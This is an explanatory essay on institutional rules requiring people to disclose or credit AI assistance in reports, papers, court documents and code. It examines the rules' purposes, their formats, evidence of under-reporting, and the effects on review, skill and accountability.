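# Rules that require people to credit AI help: effects on effort, skill, error checking and responsibility

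## What it means to credit an AI tool, and why rules require it

An AI attribution is a statement or record that an AI tool contributed to a piece of work, and sometimes of what it contributed. An attribution rule is an institution's requirement that people make or keep one. Journals, courts, universities, employers and software projects have adopted such rules as chatbots that can draft a competent page came into everyday use. Some rules require only a single sentence, while others require the name of the tool, the passages it wrote or changed, and a log of every prompt.

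A government analyst advising on whether to continue a housing subsidy might have an AI model summarise forty evaluations and draft chapters two and three of a five-chapter report. She rewrites chapter three, leaves chapter two almost unchanged and writes the recommendation herself. Under the guidance that Australia's Department of Finance gives its own staff, she would have to disclose the AI's help because its text significantly influences policy advice. Routine drafting that a staff member has reviewed and approved needs no disclosure. She could use a binary label, which tells the reader only whether AI played a part, such as "An AI model helped with this report". Or she could use a graded attribution, which gives the extent of the AI's work or the parts it did. Hers could say that the model summarised the evaluations and drafted chapters two and three, and that she rewrote chapter three.

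### Disclosure, credit, authorship and accountability

Each sentence discloses that AI was used, but doesn't settle who deserves praise for the report, whose name belongs on the cover, or who will answer to a parliamentary committee if the subsidy figures prove wrong. People who talk about "crediting the AI" tend to treat disclosure, praise, authorship and accountability as the same thing.

Credit is recognition for a contribution, and it affects pay, promotion and reputation. A language model has no career, so crediting one mostly changes what people think of the humans involved. A reader who learns that a model drafted one chapter of a report may give the analyst less credit for it. Sharing credit does not reduce the human's blame. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on authorship and generative AI, describes users who share the praise with the system but remain fully responsible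 for the result.

Authorship is a narrower status than credit. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires an author to have contributed substantially to the design or the data, drafted or critically reviewed the text, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of the work. Someone who only polished the language is named in the acknowledgements. AI help with the writing also goes there, and AI help with the analysis goes in the methods section. A chatbot cannot be an author under these rules, however much of the manuscript it drafted, because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy or originality of the work.

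Accountability means having to answer for an outcome and bear consequences for it, which is different from disclosing how the work was done. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, recounts how Deloitte's Australian firm gave a government department a 237-page report that cited papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the problem without any AI label because the report credited a law professor he knew of with a book he had never heard of, outside her field. Only the corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI system. Deloitte also agreed to refund its final instalment. The disclosure helped explain how such errors could have arisen, but the refund was a financial consequence for the firm, and a client could fairly have demanded it even if a junior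 consultant had made up the footnotes by hand.

A person can also be formally accountable for a judgment they cannot defend. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) uses the term "unowned judgment" for an evaluation or decision shaped by AI that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind. Ye's example is a peer reviewer who submits a model's objections but could not defend them if the paper's authors pushed back. The reviewer is still formally responsible. Disclosure would show that a model was used, but not whether anyone understood the objections.

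### What institutions want from attribution

Institutions give five main reasons for attribution rules, and many rules rest on more than one.

The most obvious reason to require credit is to inform the audience. This matters most where the value of the words depends partly on whose they are, as with testimony. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body for the civil courts of England and Wales, recommended in October 2026 that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool generated or influenced the substance of their statements. The aim, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), is to ensure that people give evidence in their own words. For a minister reading about a housing subsidy, whether the words are right matters more than whose they are.

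A second purpose of these rules is to give fair credit, including to people other than the tool's user. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that research depends on a fairly stable link between authorship, originality and credit. A model can reproduce someone's idea without citing them. Naming the model does not credit that person, so the paper concludes that disclosure alone will not repair attribution in science.

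Attribution can also show a checker where to look. The Council wants expert witnesses to describe their use of AI in enough detail for the other side and the court to test the evidence properly. In the analyst's case, a graded statement would lead a careful reader to check the citations in chapter two first, while a binary label would indicate only that something might need checking.

Another hope is that disclosure will make people answerable for what they submit. Campbell (2026), in *Fair Work Commission AI disclosure rules now in force for employers*, reports that anyone who uses generative AI in a case before Australia's workplace tribunal must disclose it and have a person verify every fact. A working group of the English Civil Justice Council took a different view in its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). It saw no need for an AI statement on a pleading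 that names the lawyer taking professional responsibility for it, and it worried that such statements would raise further questions and add to delays. Its final report kept that position. Both bodies want a person to answer for the contents, but they disagree about whether disclosure helps.

The fifth purpose is to protect learning. Grace (2026), in *Why Are We Asking Law Students to Disclose AI Use?*, collects the reasons universities give. One policy aims to make students habitually candid about where their work comes from. A Princeton course offers extra credit to students who show how they used AI, so that the professor can teach the method to others. Another professor's template requires a complete record of prompts and responses, partly to make prohibited use harder to hide. Grace doubts that a bare statement teaches much. A student who reports that ChatGPT wrote the first draft has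 not said how they verified it or what they changed. Employers have a similar worry that an analyst who hands every evaluation to a model may lose the skill of reading evaluations.

These purposes conflict, as Grace points out. A student who would show off a prompt for extra credit has reason to keep quiet if the same log could become evidence of misconduct. Ye draws on interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI widely but were reluctant to discuss it because colleagues might see it as laziness or weak editorial rigour. A disclosure rule in such a newsroom could reduce the credit honest staff receive and lead others to hide their AI use more, leaving the audience no better informed. The analyst faces a small version of this conflict. The graded statement is the useful one for directing scrutiny, but it is probably also the one that would hurt her reputation, because it lists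 what she did not write.

### Who responds to an attribution

How well a rule serves its purpose depends on how people react to it, and they may start reacting before they write any statement crediting AI. A worker who knows that her use of AI will be visible may use it less, check its output more carefully, or hide it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, isolated this response by hiring 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations. Some were told that a human-resources evaluator would see only their accuracy. Others were told that the evaluator would also see how often they changed an answer after seeing the AI's suggestion, and knowing this changed their behaviour.

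The evaluator judges the worker, and may be a manager, an examiner, or a client deciding whether to hire again. The reviewer looks for errors in the work. In a small office one manager may do both jobs, but judging how good an analyst is and checking whether the table on page 30 is right are separate tasks. An attribution can lower the manager's opinion of the analyst without helping anyone find a mistake in the table. Some reviewers are also overseers, whose job is to check an AI system's output and who can correct or stop it. What matters to overseers is whether the work is right.

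The remaining responder is the worker herself, some months later, judging what she can do alone. Her memory may not help much. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people wrote partly with AI and, a week later, often confused their own ideas and sentences with the machine's. It also cites a theoretical account in which assistance makes a task feel easier, so users overrate their own ability. In principle, a record made at the time could correct her view of her own ability, but only if it showed which parts she did and she read it.

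### From the rule to the skill

Suppose the department wants its rule to keep analysts competent. For that to work, three things have to happen. The analyst has to disclose her use of AI accurately. Her manager's reaction, or her expectation of one, has to change how she works, for example by leading her to read more of the evaluations herself. And she has to do this often enough, over months, to maintain her ability. Ahmetoglu and colleagues note that disclosure statements are still rare in published research although most researchers use AI tools, so in that field the first step often doesn't happen.

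Researchers use a separate term, reliance, for how often a person adopts the AI's output or recommendation. Someone who accepts a phone keyboard's suggested word six times out of ten has a reliance of 60 per cent. Whether that is good or bad depends on how often the suggestions are right. Almog's measure counts only the times a worker switched to the AI's answer, so a worker who agreed with the AI from the start is not counted as relying on it.

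Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. For example, a cashier rings up two coffees, mistypes a key so that the till shows £48, and asks the customer for £48. A person can rely heavily on an accurate tool without automation bias, and someone who rejects good suggestions out of embarrassment relies on the tool less without getting better at judging its output.

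Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a tool now does the task. A driver who could once cross a strange city with a paper map may, after ten years of satellite navigation, get lost when the phone battery dies. The dead battery creates an unaided test, which measures what a person can do without the tool. Without such a test, deskilling goes unnoticed because the driver arrives on time as long as the phone works.

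Most studies cover one link of this chain. Almog's experiment tests how visibility affects behaviour within a job of about 30 minutes. The task recorded each worker's reliance on the AI, so nobody had to report it truthfully, and half an hour is too short for a skill to fade. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) surveys experiments that randomly assigned access to an AI tool and let participants use it as they liked. The effects on later performance were mixed, and the experiments did not vary whether people had to report AI use. Combining these findings to argue that visibility preserves skill, by reducing reliance and so increasing practice, requires an inference across different people and tasks. That inference is weak because a worker who ignores the AI to look confident may simply guess instead of practising.

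### What a label experiment can show

Much of the evidence on how people respond to attribution comes from randomised label experiments. In a typical study, a researcher plants known mistakes, called seeded errors, in a report and gives it to two hundred reviewers. A coin toss decides whether each copy carries a source label marking the report as coming from an AI, so the two groups differ only by chance in skill, patience and opinion of AI. The researcher then counts how many seeded errors each reviewer finds. If reviewers with the label find 60 per cent of the errors and those without it find 50 per cent, and the gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the label caused the increase of ten percentage points.

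Other experiments vary the wording of the disclosure. *How to Disclose?* (2026) showed participants crowdfunding pitches adapted from real Kickstarter projects. Every pitch contained an AI disclosure, and the experiment randomly varied features such as how explicit the disclosure was and how much AI involvement it described. This design can show how backers react to each wording, but not which wording project creators would choose or whether they would disclose at all.

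A rule requiring disclosure can also change how reviewers treat reports without a label, so its overall effect may differ from the label's. In a hypothetical example, analysts produce 100 AI-assisted reports, each with one serious error, and reviewers normally catch 50 of the errors. The department then adopts a disclosure rule, and 40 of the reports honestly disclose the AI help. The detection rate on those 40 rises from 50 to 60 per cent, as in the experiment, so reviewers catch four more errors. But reviewers who have learned to expect a label may check unlabelled reports less carefully. If their detection rate on the other 60 falls to 45 per cent, they miss three errors they would have caught before. The net gain is then one more error caught per 100 reports, although the label raised detection by ten percentage points on the reports that carried it.

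The arithmetic still depends on the reports staying the same. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign the disclosure after the text is written. Under a rule, the analyst writes with the disclosure in mind, and she may check the model's citations more carefully or move her drafting to a private account. Honest disclosure isn't random either. If conscientious analysts disclose and careless ones don't, the labelled reports will be the better ones, and the extra scrutiny will go to the reports that need it less.

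Rules that require people to credit AI help also tend to come with other requirements. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025) describes model contract clauses that require a consultant who uses AI to obtain the buyer's approval, check the accuracy of the output and keep detailed records. If errors fell after a department adopted all three requirements, the records might not have contributed to the drop.

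## Choosing what the rule should record

An attribution rule has to specify which uses of AI people must record. In an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74 per cent were unclear about what they should disclose, although support for disclosure was strong. Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, also reports that 44 per cent worried that disclosure would lower other people's opinion of their work, and that only 36 per cent recorded their AI use as they went along. Some of those who didn't may have had nothing to record, since 35 per cent of arts and humanities respondents never use AI tools in their research.

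The press responded by updating its guidelines for authors and editors, including a policy on disclosure in journal manuscripts. Book and article authors must now disclose any "significant" use of AI and verify whatever it generated. How much this clears up the confusion depends on the examples used to explain "significant".

Researchers have good reason to be unsure whether they must disclose an AI grammar check. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, part of a section the ICMJE added to its recommendations in January 2026, tells journals to require authors to disclose whether they used AI-assisted technologies in producing the work. The ICMJE's advice to editors, *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, describes spell-checking and grammar correction as generally acceptable but doesn't specify whether authors must disclose them. Most large publishers exempt such help. Ahmetoglu and colleagues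 reviewed the policies of 11 publishers and found that authors typically need not mention help with grammar, style or basic editing, but must disclose text, code, figures or ideas that a model generated.

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the open-source operating system, use examples to show what their rule covers. Their *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* exempt spelling fixes, the completion of variable names and mechanical renaming. They cover a new function from a chatbot, a file that a coding assistant drafted and a person tidied up, and a description of a change that an AI wrote or translated. A contributor can compare her own case with these examples, which is easier than deciding whether the help was significant. No list will settle every case between fixing a typo and supplying an argument, but a rule-writer can at least specify whether the rule covers shortening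 a paragraph.

### Binary or graded, whole work or part

A yes-or-no label for AI use is quick to fill in and easy to count. Police officers who write reports with Draft One, an AI drafting tool, must tick a box to show they used it. But the tick becomes less useful to a reviewer as AI use spreads. If 95 of 100 reports are ticked, a reviewer who gives ticked reports extra attention rules out only five.

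People who write with AI also see its help as a matter of degree. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 IBM employees to imagine writing a work document with a partner. They randomly assigned 77 an AI partner and 78 a human colleague. For each kind of help, respondents chose a level of authorship, which the researchers scored from −3 (respondent sole author) through 0 (equal authors) to +3 (partner sole author).

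| What the partner did | Average score, AI partner | Average score, human colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Revised tone and style | −1.83 | −1.45 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote as many paragraphs as the respondent | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turned the respondent's notes into cohesive text | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Wrote everything | 2.05 | 2.70 |

Respondents gave more credit for contributions to content than for contributions to form, and they usually gave the AI less credit than a colleague for the same work. They considered a colleague who did an equal share of the writing an equal author, but considered the AI a secondary author for the same share. The differences between the AI and a colleague for new ideas and for synthesising notes could be due to chance. In their comments, respondents said that a person makes an effort, decides to start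 the work and answers for it afterwards. An AI that produced a complete text without being asked scored 2.48, compared with 1.85 for one that did so on request, perhaps because respondents saw the request as part of the human's work.

The survey is good evidence against treating all AI help alike, although every respondent worked for one technology company and almost a third developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their job. It is weaker evidence about what a rule should record, because the respondents were judging what was fair to the writers, while a reviewer wants to know where the mistakes might be. Suppose a model adds three citations to a finished chapter. By the survey's standards, a few sentences deserve an acknowledgement at most, but after the Deloitte affair a reviewer should check those sentences first. A form that graded AI help by the credit it deserved would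 list them near the bottom.

So a rule meant to direct scrutiny should put recording what AI did, and where in the work, ahead of any overall percentage. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires authors to detail which elements of the work AI generated. The kernel guidelines suggest that contributors name the portions a tool affected, and warn them to expect more scrutiny the more of a contribution the tool generated. Binary and graded labels may also affect workers' effort differently.

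### Prose, form, tag or log

Many journals leave authors to write a disclosure in their own words. Ahmetoglu and colleagues tested whether authors disclose more when they fill in a form. Their tool, DAISY, lists six activities, including brainstorming, coding, analysis and drafting. The author marks AI support for each as none, low, medium or high and can add a note on where it occurred. Other fields cover the tools and their versions, the data the author gave them and the human review. DAISY then generates a statement that the author can edit.

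Thirty-one academics each chose a paper they had helped to write, wrote a statement about it unaided, and then used the DAISY form to generate another. The researchers counted how many of six elements each statement contained: the tool, its version, where in the manuscript it was used, the purpose, the extent of AI involvement, and a declaration that the authors remain responsible. Unaided statements averaged 1.90 elements, generated statements 4.42, and edited versions of the generated statements 4.19. Purpose was the only element that most unaided statements included. The location of the AI's work appeared in 16 per cent of them and its extent in 13 per cent, compared with 81 and 74 per cent of the generated statements.

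The instructions had named five of the six elements, but the academics still left most of them out. Rule-writers who publish a careful paragraph on what a disclosure must contain should probably expect similar omissions. One participant first wrote that ChatGPT had assisted with grammar edits. After using the form, they reported that AI had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and generated or revised several figures or tables. Their first statement had left out the uses that publishers want to know about and mentioned only grammar edits, which most publishers exempt from disclosure.

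The improvement is probably real but worth less than the study suggests. Everyone used DAISY second, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. The form also has fields for the very elements the researchers were counting, and the score measures whether a statement mentions something, such as the extent of AI use, not whether the answer is true. The form had no category for searching or summarising literature, though three statements mentioned such uses, so any closed list needs a line for "other". The academics found the form easy, and the researchers estimate that it takes five to ten minutes. Fifteen of the 31 academics preferred the edited statement, nine preferred their own unaided version and seven preferred the automatic text, which one of the academics thought sounded like a robot.

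IBM built a shorter questionnaire based on He and colleagues' survey. The AI Attribution Toolkit, described in IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, has three main questions: how much work the human did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The user gets a short or long statement in a standard format, like the Creative Commons licences that set terms for reusing work online. Work done without AI gets the label "AIA No AI v1.0". A standard code like this lets a library or employer sort thousands of documents, which free prose doesn't. The toolkit is voluntary and relies on users to answer honestly, and IBM offers no test of whether the resulting statements are more accurate than ones users write themselves.

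Programmers have the most compact format, a one-line tag in the message attached to each saved change to the code. Some coding tools add their names to the "Co-authored-by" line, which programmers use to share credit with human colleagues. The Linux kernel's developers chose "Assisted-by" instead. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), their policy grew out of a meeting of maintainers in late 2025 and shipped with Linux 7.0. Johanna Larsson, a developer who writes at jola.dev, prefers the kernel's wording because she thinks Claude no more co-authored her code than her text editor did. "Assisted-by" lets a rule-writer require a record of the tool's use without settling who deserves authorship.

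If software writes the record, users can't forget to credit AI or misreport its help, but the software's errors go into everyone's record at once. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reports that Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began adding "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to programmers' code changes, even for people who hadn't used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and had turned off its chat features. Microsoft reversed this in version 1.119.

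A full log of prompts and replies appeals most to teachers, who care about how students work as well as what they hand in. Since 1 September 2026, every syllabus at the University of British Columbia has had to state how students may or may not use generative AI in submitted work. The UBC Centre for Teaching, Learning and Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Syllabus Language* advises instructors to set out how students should disclose permitted use, and notes that some may want students to keep records of their exchanges with the tool. The details can vary by assignment, so an instructor can fit the record to what each one teaches, but a student taking five courses may have to learn five formats. The kernel guidelines call for a shorter record, in which contributors include the prompts if there were only a few and otherwise summarise the session.

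### One report in three formats

Suppose the analyst's housing-subsidy report contains one serious error. Evaluation 17 found that the subsidy raised rents, but the model summarized it as finding that the subsidy lowered them. Chapter two repeats the mistake, and the analyst relied on it in her recommendation. A reviewer has three hours, but he needs fifteen minutes to compare one evaluation with the report, so comparing all forty would take him ten hours.

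If the tag reads "Assisted-by: LLM", he knows that a language model helped somewhere in five chapters, but he has no reason to check one part before another. He has time to check only twelve evaluations. If he picks them at random, there is a 30 per cent chance that number 17 is among them.

A completed form might read:

> AI use was high in summarising sources, covering all forty evaluations, and in drafting chapter two. AI also drafted chapter three, which the analyst then rewrote. The analyst wrote the recommendation in their own words, relying on the AI summaries. The analyst compared chapter three with the original evaluations, but nobody has done this for chapter two.

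Chapter two cites twelve evaluations, including number 17, so the reviewer can check them all in three hours. He still has to read carefully, but he is reading the right document. He also learns that the recommendation depends on the summaries. A form that recorded only who wrote the words would have marked the recommendation as entirely human, which could have led him away from the page where the error does the most harm.

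An automatic log gives the reviewer every prompt and reply, perhaps three hundred of them. He can look up the summary of evaluation 17, but he has no reason to think it is wrong until he opens the evaluation itself. The log also doesn't show what the analyst read outside the chat window. It becomes useful once someone has found the error, because the reviewer can then see that the mistake came from the model and search for other passages that used the same summary. A department could reasonably have the analyst submit the form and keep the log in case an error is found later.

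### Who sees the record, and who checked the work

The reviewer can have all this information without it being made public. Medical journals want both private and public disclosure. The ICMJE has authors describe their use of AI in the cover letter, which goes to the editor, and in the paper itself, which is public. *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, also requires a specific disclosure in the acknowledgements, RheumNow reported in August 2026.

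The kernel's tag goes into a permanent public history, and in July 2026 its developers argued about whether it belonged there. The original format named the AI tool and the exact model version. Christian Brauner (2026) proposed cutting the names, complaining that the project's history had become free advertising for AI companies. Jakub Kicinski (2026) had already written a script to strip the tags from the networking code. Someone replying to Brauner defended the names, pointing out that they would let the project find the affected code if a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or if a model was prone to a particular kind of security flaw, but wouldn't guess whether either use would ever arise.

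Jonathan Corbet (2026) posted a revised version of the proposal but was reluctant to apply it without a consensus. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* now gives the format as "Assisted-by: LLM", with room for the names of specialised analysis tools. In the discussion of Corbet's version, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that a coding agent could easily add a few words on what it had done, such as "design, codegen, tests". That would make the tag a graded attribution with almost no extra work for the contributor, though he didn't ask for that version to include it.

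The kernel's developers had to choose because they used one line both to inform reviewers and to keep a permanent record. Most employers can instead keep the model's name and version in an internal file, in case the model proves faulty, and show the reviewer which parts used AI and what checks were done. A public statement is worth adding where the audience needs to know, as with a witness's evidence.

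Attribution rules also differ in whether they require a named person to have checked the result:

| Setting | What people record about AI | What a human must do |
|---|---|---|
| Medical journals following the ICMJE | Which tool they used, how and for what purpose | Authors review the output and answer for the whole paper |
| Linux kernel | A tag, with details of prompts, affected portions and testing encouraged | A named person reviews all the AI-generated code and signs off |
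| Australia's Fair Work Commission | That they used generative AI in the case | A person verifies every fact |
| UBC courses | Whatever the instructor decides | Whatever the instructor decides |

The Linux kernel has the clearest arrangement. One line reports the AI tool, and another, "Signed-off-by", names the person who takes full responsibility for the code. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify that a contribution meets the project's terms.

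A signature alone can become a formality, however. DAISY's statements usually included a declaration of responsibility, but reviewers learn little about any one paper from a sentence that software adds for nearly everyone. A specific statement, such as "I compared every figure in chapter three with its source", is much more informative and easier to expose if false. Kicinski similarly thought it far more important for code contributors to explain in plain English how they found a bug, whether they had proved it was real and how it affects users. People may find such details easier to supply than a history of their AI use. In the Oxford survey, 80 per cent said they always cross-check AI output, more than twice the share who keep records of using it.

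He and colleagues suggest that crediting AI could itself prompt people to check its work. They cite two lawyers who unknowingly filed cases invented by ChatGPT in a US court in 2023, and argue that the lawyers might have relied on AI less if they'd had to reason about how they used it. The researchers' survey didn't test this idea. A rule requiring the lawyers to confirm they had looked up each case would have addressed the failure more directly, whether or not it mentioned AI.

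### The case for not requiring disclosure

If a named person has checked the work and will answer for it, crediting the AI may add nothing. Harlan Krumholz, a professor of medicine at Yale and editor-in-chief of the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC), explained in a 2026 editorial why his journal doesn't require authors to disclose AI use. *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* (Turner, 2026) summarizes the editorial as saying that authors remain responsible for what they publish, and that AI that helped to conduct the research still belongs in the methods section. This seems to be a change of policy, because in November 2024 the American College of Cardiology's *State of the Art Review Discusses Risk and Potential of AI* (2024) cited JACC's policy as an example of required disclosure for AI-assisted writing.

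Turner, who teaches at the University of Virginia, agrees with Krumholz and adds that collecting disclosures doesn't help a journal judge whether the results support the conclusions. Editors and reviewers have to check the evidence and references anyway, because people also cite the wrong paper. He also argues that only honest authors end up explaining themselves, since dishonest ones leave the disclosure box empty. Turner still requires his students to disclose AI use so that he can see what they practised, but he finds that even an accurate account doesn't tell him whether they learned anything.

 

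The best reply comes from people who review code. In July 2026 Jeff Layton proposed dropping the kernel's tag, arguing that many contributors ignored it and nobody could say what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer, answered that he wanted the information so he could tell "how do I review this patch", since a patch that an AI helped to write needs a different kind of review. He didn't care about statistics or the tag's wording. Another maintainer, Laurent Pinchart, used the information to decide how much priority to give a patch, and said any readable note at submission would do.

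Their argument is a direct reply to Krumholz's. Responsibility determines who answers for an error that review has missed, but a reviewer with a few hours has to decide where to look for errors in the first place. Reviewers normally get some guidance from the writing itself. A fluent paragraph with apt references used to suggest that its author had read them, but a model can produce the same paragraph when nobody has read them. Turner is right that people also cite the wrong paper, but a reviewer who knows that a model supplied the references can start by checking that the papers exist.

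The argument holds only if reviewers get the information in time to act on it, and do so. Kernel maintainers can demand more tests, put a patch at the back of the queue or reject it. A line in a published paper's acknowledgements comes too late for reviewers to take steps like these. Kicinski also objected that inexperienced developers who trust the model's output tend to leave the tag off, even though their patches need it most.

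Krumholz's exception for the methods section narrows the disagreement further. Readers need to know how researchers produced a result to judge it. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, likewise wants authors to report AI tools there as they would any other research instrument. On that principle, the housing analyst would not have to disclose that the model drafted chapter three, which she rewrote, but she would have to disclose that it summarised the forty evaluations, because she used those summaries in reaching her recommendation.

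## Getting people to report their AI use truthfully

Kernel maintainers can review an AI-assisted patch differently only if its author tells them AI was involved. Under most attribution rules, only the person who used the tool knows it was used, so the record depends on that person's honesty, memory and idea of what counts as AI help. The available figures suggest that most AI use goes unreported, even where an institution asks about it directly.

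### How often authors disclose

Some medical journals ask every author about AI use. The BMJ Group has required authors to disclose and describe it since April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of the group's journals between April and November 2024. Authors disclosed using AI in 1,431 of them (5.7 per cent), mostly to improve the writing. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7 per cent) at 13 JAMA Network journals. The rate rose from 1.6 per cent in September 2023 to 4.2 per cent in May 2025.

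A low rate could mean that few authors used AI. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), the published version of the BMJ study, compares its 5.7 per cent with earlier estimates of AI use ranging from 28 to 76 per cent. Some of those estimates came from surveys of researchers' general use, and someone who drafts grant applications with a chatbot may have written a given paper without one. The BMJ manuscripts also had between eight and nine authors on average, and whoever filled in the form may not have known whether the others used AI. Still, Roy Perlis thinks AI use is "absolutely underreported", and told MedPage Today (2026) that "we simply have to trust authors to be honest".

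AI detectors give a second estimate, from the manuscripts themselves. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) ran one on submissions to its ten journals, and it flagged 23 per cent of the abstracts from 2024 (Evanko and Di Natale, *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). Fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required it (Price, 2025, *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*). *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) classified 11.2 per cent of publications in *JAMA Network Open* as containing AI-generated text by March 2025, but only a small number acknowledged any.

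The lowest disclosure rate comes from published papers. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, about one in a thousand. They matched keywords in the methods and acknowledgements, then used a language model to separate writing help from AI use in the research itself. This search would miss a statement in a cover letter or a separate declaration before the references, so the true rate is probably higher.

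By early 2025 the disclosure rate in He and Bu's sample had reached 0.43 per cent, and they estimate that about forty papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. Some of the papers that disclosed nothing may have broken no rule, because many publishers exempt polishing, and a method that compares word frequencies across whole groups of papers can't distinguish a polished sentence from a generated one. But two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with an AI policy, and about 70 per cent of the journals in the wider study had such a policy. If the policies were prompting many disclosures, one would expect those journals to account for a larger share, though 76 papers is a small number and some of the policies may be newer than the papers.

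Each of these comparisons has a different flaw, but the gap between use and disclosure is wide in all of them, so it's reasonable to believe the gap exists without trusting any one estimate of its size.

### Credit in open-source code

People cite a figure of about 30 per cent for how often AI is credited in open-source software. It comes from *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025), which analysed 14,300 commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Kraishan found them by searching commit messages for the name of an AI tool or a phrase such as "ai generated". Of these commits, 29.5 per cent stated that AI had written something, 1 per cent acknowledged its help, and 64.8 per cent only mentioned a tool, as in "Adding Copilot support". A programmer who adds Copilot support to an app may have written all the code by hand, while one who used Copilot but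 didn't mention it isn't in the sample. The 29.5 per cent therefore doesn't measure compliance, and nobody can use it to work out what share of AI users give credit.

A count that starts from all commits gives a much lower number. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) scanned 589,798 commits to widely used software packages over the year to 29 July 2026. It found explicit markers, such as an AI named as author or co-author or in an "Assisted-by" line, on 2.93 per cent of them. The monthly rate rose from 0.48 to 5.32 per cent. As a rough guide to actual use, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate by Daniotti and colleagues that AI was already generating 29 to 30 per cent of US programmers' Python functions by the end of 2024. Functions aren't commits and the programmers differ, but a gap that wide probably includes a good deal of undisclosed AI use.

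Asking people to disclose AI use doesn't close the gap between use and reporting. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked at eight scientific Python projects, all of which ask contributors to disclose AI use. In the median project, contributors disclosed it in 4.56 per cent of the changes they proposed in 2026. Among 11 quantum-computing projects, only three of which ask for disclosure, the median was 0.43 per cent. Asking may have helped, or the two groups of programmers may use AI differently. In one project, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits with a disclosure, so a project's rate may be a poor guide to what its typical contributor does.

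Much of the recent increase in credit seems to come from software that adds it automatically. In the critical packages, co-author lines from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 97 commits in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026, while Copilot's went from one to two. Kraishan similarly found explicit credit in 80.5 per cent of the commits that mentioned Claude and 9 per cent of those that mentioned Copilot. This is more likely to be because Claude Code adds the line by default than because Claude's users are more candid. Other agents leave little or no trace. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, concludes that such agents account for a substantial share of the activity that earlier surveys missed.

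### What a missing statement tells the reader

Suppose the housing department requires analysts to disclose AI use, and a reviewer opens a report with no statement. He can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to work out how likely it is that the analyst used AI anyway. Let u be the share of all reports that analysts write with AI, and r the share of AI users who disclose it. If nobody who worked unaided claims to have used AI, then:

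P(AI used, given no statement) = u(1 − r) / [u(1 − r) + (1 − u)]

If analysts write 60 of every 100 reports with AI and disclose it in 10 per cent of those, six reports carry a statement and 94 don't. Analysts wrote 54 of those 94 with AI, so the probability that a report without a statement involved AI is 54/94, or 57 per cent. The reviewer learns almost nothing from the missing statement, because the probability was 60 per cent before he looked for one.

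| Share of AI users who disclose | Reports without a statement | Of these, written with AI | Probability that AI was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94 | 54 | 57% |
| 50% | 70 | 30 | 43% |
| 90% | 46 | 6 | 13% |

About 93 per cent of AI users would have to disclose their use for a missing statement to mean "no AI" nine times out of ten. The disclosure rate among AI users at the BMJ journals appears to be far lower. If authors had used AI in half of the manuscripts and disclosed it in 5.7 per cent of all manuscripts, there would be a 47 per cent chance that a manuscript without a disclosure involved AI.

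A department that adopts a disclosure rule should therefore tell its reviewers to check unlabelled reports exactly as carefully as they did before.

Requiring people to state "I did not use AI" doesn't remove the problem, because those who would have stayed silent about their use can make the statement falsely. Readers seem to suspect this. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), one group of people counted emojis in pictures for a bonus, in some cases with a language model's answers available. Then 491 British participants could give up some of their own money to destroy part of that bonus. On average, they destroyed 36 per cent of the bonus of workers who had used the model on all five tasks. They also destroyed more of the bonus of workers who reported never using it than of workers whom the software had recorded as never using it, so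 honest non-users lost money because other people might have lied.

### The price of honesty

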